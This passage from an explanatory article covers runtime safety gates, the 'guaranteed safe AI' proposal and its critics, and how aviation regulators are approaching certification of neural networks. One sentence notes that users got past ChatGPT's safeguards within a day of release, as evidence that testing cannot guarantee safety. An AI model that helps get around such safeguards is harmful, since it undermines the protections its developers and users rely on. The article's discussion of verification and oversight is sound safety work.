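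A gate with a longer safety record protects against human error. Since 2014, many American F-16 fighters have carried software that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software takes over, levels the wings and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness.

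A gate works only if it can measure the danger and a safe action is always available. The tank and the fighter meet both conditions. A car can brake for any solid object in its path without recognizing a pedestrian, but braking hard on a highway for a plastic bag can cause a crash. On a power grid, a gate can block a command that would overload a line, but disconnecting customers is itself the harm the operator wants to avoid.

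### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this kind of reasoning to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. Dalrymple was then at ARIA, the British agency behind the Safeguarded AI program. Their proposal has three parts, all of which the tank has in miniature:

- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. For the tank, it is a level between 1 and 9 m.
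- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the tank, it consists of the limits on inflow and the strength of the pump.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Controller verification differs from ordinary network verification mainly by including a world model. A tool can prove that a network never opens a valve beyond a certain point by analyzing the network alone, but it needs a model of the pipes to prove that the street won't flood.

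Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide this kind of guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car's record of a million safe miles also becomes less informative if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

Critics reply that nobody can make the world model accurate enough. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong that proofs about the physical world can cover only rough approximations of it, and only over short periods. Small errors add up. If the pump lowers the level by 1 cm a minute less than the model assumes, a forecast for the whole day will be wrong by 14.4 m, more than the height of the tank. A guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of its model, as a simulated test depends on the accuracy of its simulator.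 People, including attackers, are much harder to model than pumps.

Existing proofs make compromises of this kind. In one set of competition problems, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 questions about whether a neural controller keeps a small drone stable. The problems model the drone as another small neural network, trained to imitate the equations of flight. The proofs apply to that network, so someone still has to find out how far a real drone's behavior departs from it.

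Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be cautious instead of accurate. It can allow for more than will actually happen, and it can include several competing models when nobody knows which is right. The tank's model allows any inflow up to 0.5 m a minute instead of predicting the rain, and the proof covers every case. Errors also don't accumulate, because the gate reads the level again each minute and the model has to be right only one minute ahead.

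If the engineers allow for an inflow of 0.9 m a minute, though, no program can guarantee the level, because the pump removes only 0.8 m. The failed proof would still be useful, since it would show that the waterworks needs a stronger pump or an overflow channel. But for an AI that advises a government or writes software for millions of people, a model cautious enough to cover everything that might happen would probably rule out nearly every action.

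The reply is therefore convincing for equipment whose state engineers can measure often and correct quickly, but much weaker where harm takes years to appear or depends on how people respond. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that terms such as "harm" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once when no single one is adequate. For critical resources, physical limits are a better place to start because engineers already agree on many of them.

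### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators require evidence of safety before an aircraft flies, so they have had to decide what evidence to accept for a neural network. They currently keep learned software out of roles where a failure would be most dangerous. Aviation's software levels run from A, the most critical, to D, where a failure would have a minor effect, and E, where it would have none.

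The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept machine learning only in components below Levels A and B, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The developer must also train the network on labeled examples before installing it, and the network may not keep learning in flight. The three engineers work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which all have an interest in getting such systems approved, but they describe the technical difficulties frankly.

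In conventional aviation software, engineers trace each written requirement to the code that carries it out. They cannot trace a requirement to a particular weight in a neural network, whose intended behavior comes largely from its training data. Aviation standards also measure how much of a program the tests have exercised, but every input to a network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and provide almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

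The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is learning from individual projects instead of writing general rules first. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that AI must be shown to be safe before anyone uses it in aviation. In an early case, Collins Aerospace wanted to replace a slower conventional calculation with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a Level D function, in which the pilot makes the decision. It gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, the training data and the test results. Their agreement on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules is a precedent, though for a system whose mistakes a pilot can ignore.

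EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the American body SAE are preparing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first version will cover only Levels C and D. EUROCAE asked for comments on a draft in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Publication was due in mid-2026, but the working group's page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. A study of how the standard might apply to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

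The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and has too little on evaluating the finished one. It wants developers to set requirements for properties such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the conditions of use, and then to show that the installed system meets them. Network verification suits this approach because the tools examine the trained network itself. The ACAS Xu results also support the FAA's concern, since careful researchers trained those networks and a quarter of the checks still failed. But training records can reveal problems that the tools can't, such as a data set with no examples of icy runways.

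EASA has been expanding its guidance faster than its approvals. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that regulators should also ask whether the person's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong.

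It is less clear how regulators would treat a network behind a gate. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring both runtime monitors and formal analysis of networks as ways to comply. They also report that a learned component must meet the same standard of rigor even if it is part of a larger system. In conventional aircraft design, an independent safeguard can justify less demanding checks on the part it guards. If regulators don't extend this to neural networks, developers will have less reason to build gates.

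Researchers have not settled these questions either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work done between 2021 and 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Outside aviation, the evidence often comes later. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that the FAA usually gets involved early in a system's development, while the federal car-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. The committee found that existing AI guidance can't by itself meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems, and called for new standards, regulations and test methods.

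It also proposes that manufacturers demonstrate or prove that a system is sufficiently safe before its broad use, rather than leaving safety to be investigated after accidents. Groups that want to deploy machine learning in such systems would submit their plans to review boards modeled on those that approve medical research on people. By comparison, the EU's AI Act will let the vendor of a pressure model for a waterworks assess its own product. A review board would be stricter, but its members would face the same problem as the aviation regulators, who have yet to agree on what evidence would be enough for a neural network whose failure could kill people.
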